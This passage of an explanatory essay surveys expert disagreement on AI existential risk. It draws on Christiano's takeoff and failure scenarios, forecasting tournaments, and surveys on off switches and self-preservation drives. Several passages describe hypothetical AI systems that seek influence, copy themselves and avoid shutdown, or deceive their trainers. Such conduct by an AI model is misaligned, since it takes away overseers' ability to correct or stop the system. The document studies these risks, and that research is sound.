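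Christiano is the strongest counterexample to the idea that fear of AI depends on foom. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. That is extremely fast by historical standards, but it would give everyone warning. He answered Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees by saying that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to invent things, so there were easy gains once it began to favor that ability in our ancestors. Engineers work on useful abilities from the start, so he argued that they should expect smoother progress.

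Christiano's fears don't require a sudden jump. In *What Failure Looks Like*, machines get very good at improving whatever we can measure, such as reported crimes or quarterly profits, and gradually steer society away from what those measures were meant to represent. People notice that something is wrong but understand too little of the system to correct it. He also describes a faster ending, in which many AI systems have learned to seek influence and a crisis makes large numbers of them fail together.

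His figure of about 50 percent covers more than an AI takeover. In a 2023 post he put the chance of a takeover at 22 percent, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 percent. Hanson's figure of less than 1 percent is for a narrower event, so part of the gap between the two men comes from estimating different things.

### Eight weeks of argument

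The Forecasting Research Institute has done the most careful work on what divides the two camps. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on an earlier tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) exchanged arguments for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for alarm.

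The institute tested that suspicion in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The participants argued for eight weeks, on a forum and in video calls with moderators. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

At the start, the median skeptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median worried participant put it at 25 percent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

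The two sides hardly differed on how broadly capable AI would become. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. If only such AI could cause the catastrophe, dividing each group's median risk of catastrophe by its median chance that such AI arrives gives the risk once it does. That risk is about 0.13 percent for the skeptics and about 23 percent for the worried group. Convincing the skeptics that such AI was certain to arrive would therefore have barely changed their estimate of the risk.

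This is strong evidence that people can expect machines to beat us at nearly everything and still not expect them to kill us. It is weaker evidence about whether intelligence is one thing, because thousands of specialized programs could beat people in 95 percent of domains, as could one mind. Nobody asked the forecasters whether a single improvement would raise every ability together. The question came up indirectly when some skeptics predicted a long tail of tasks that would still need people, and when one worried participant, summarizing the skeptics' case, mentioned their complaint about vague concepts such as "intelligence".

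Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups' written disagreement was mostly about four other questions: how soon AI would develop far enough, how often AI systems would acquire goals that gave them a reason to kill everyone, whether killing everyone would remain very hard, and how well society would respond. As examples of people who would be hard to reach, the skeptics pointed to remote Arctic towns and subsistence farmers in Papua New Guinea. The worried group replied that a superintelligence could change the world so much that nobody would be out of reach.

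The participants also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would discover that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

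Another of their questions, labeled "AI writes AI", comes close to the issue of self-improvement. All eight worried participants who answered it, and nine of the ten skeptics, said that a yes would raise their estimate of the risk. Success in a single subject mattered much less to the skeptics. Seven of eight worried participants would have become more concerned if AI solved novel problems in mathematics, but six of nine skeptics said it would make no difference. The proofs of 2026 would give anyone who still thinks that way no reason to change their estimate.

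Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed can't represent everyone else. They also made these forecasts when GPT-4 was a few weeks old.

### A survey of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed more people in less depth. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

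None of the nine asks whether intelligence is one thing. Field even defined AGI in a way that avoids the issue, as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, whatever else it can do. The answers formed two clusters all the same. Field calls one "AI as a controllable tool" and the other "AI as an uncontrollable agent". These are the average ratings for five of the statements:

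| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

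Of these five statements, the one about the off switch divided safety researchers from academics most, by 1.64 points. Timing came next, at 1.32. The gap over self-preservation was only 0.36, so many academics apparently expect AI to develop such drives and also expect people to be able to turn it off. (All the safety researchers' averages are whole numbers of sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered. One person changing their mind could move an average by half a point.)

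Field thinks much of the skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Only 21 percent of respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

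But people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, which would produce the same pattern. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at only −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so the two share about 5 percent of their variation. A short passage that Field gave respondents to read barely changed their answers. The superforecasters who spent 80 hours on the subject and still weren't persuaded are even stronger evidence that ignorance isn't the main cause of skepticism.

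### What people argue about in interviews

In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analyzed, beliefs about causes made up 40 percent of the underlying disagreements over existential risk, forecasts 26 percent, and definitions only 4 percent. If the two sides disagreed mostly because they meant different things by "intelligence", the share for definitions should be much larger. But the 40 percent could still include disagreements over whether one improvement would raise every ability.

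The catalog of arguments suggests that little of the disagreement is about whether intelligence is one thing. Twelve speakers on the pessimistic side argued that a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human welfare would eliminate humanity. On the optimistic side, ten saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, partly because they thought current AI was narrow. Eight said the danger was human misuse, and five said that machines that never evolved would lack the drive to dominate. Only one made the argument closest to Hanson's, that improving one part of a complex system just creates bottlenecks in the others.

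Some speakers drew the opposite of the usual conclusion from each view of intelligence. Four pessimists argued that AI minds could be so unlike ours that we would fail to recognize or predict what they were doing. Kelly also describes AI minds as alien, but he finds this reassuring. Four optimists argued that real intelligence includes weighing many goals and reasoning about ethics, so an AI clever enough to destroy the world would not want to. They treat intelligence as more of a single thing than Yudkowsky does, since he thinks great skill can serve any goal.

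### Goals, timing and control

People in every one of these studies disagree about whether AI will have goals of its own. The question also came up in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts. Some of them denied that AI has true goals and blamed any harm on human values imprinted on the model. Others thought a conflict of goals unlikely but "rapidly catastrophic" if it happened. This disagreement is about unity of agency, one of the four senses of "one thing". That sense therefore matters a great deal, though it is the furthest from what most people mean by intelligence.

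Beliefs about alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend, matter more to the worried than to the skeptics. One worried forecaster in the 2023 project said 95 percent of his concern rested on whether researchers would solve scalable oversight and learn to prevent AI from deceiving its trainers. He thought we would be fine if they succeeded and gave us even odds if they failed. Before worrying more, the skeptics wanted to see new lethal technologies or an AI that tried to seize power, so progress on alignment would do little to change their minds.

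Beliefs about whether intelligence is one thing probably have the most influence on forecasts of timing. The two groups of forecasters agreed closely on whether AI could do most mental work by 2100, but not on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. A forecaster has reason to expect the earlier date if one kind of progress raises every ability, and the later date if progress requires thousands of separate advances. The groups were not far apart on the risk over the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance, and the skeptics 30 percent, to at least one of several terrible outcomes, including extinction and the loss of half the world's population.

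People can agree about whether intelligence is one thing and still disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a worried person gives a 50 percent chance that AI's abilities will improve rapidly together, a 40 percent chance that its goals would then conflict with ours, and a 50 percent chance that nobody could stop it. Multiplied together, these give a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose a skeptic also gives 50 percent to rapid improvement, but only 2 percent to a conflict of goals and 10 percent to a failure to stop it, which gives 0.1 percent. If both became certain that intelligence was one thing and would improve rapidly, their estimates would double, to 20 percent and 0.2 percent. They would still differ by a factor of a hundred, because their whole disagreement is about goals and control.
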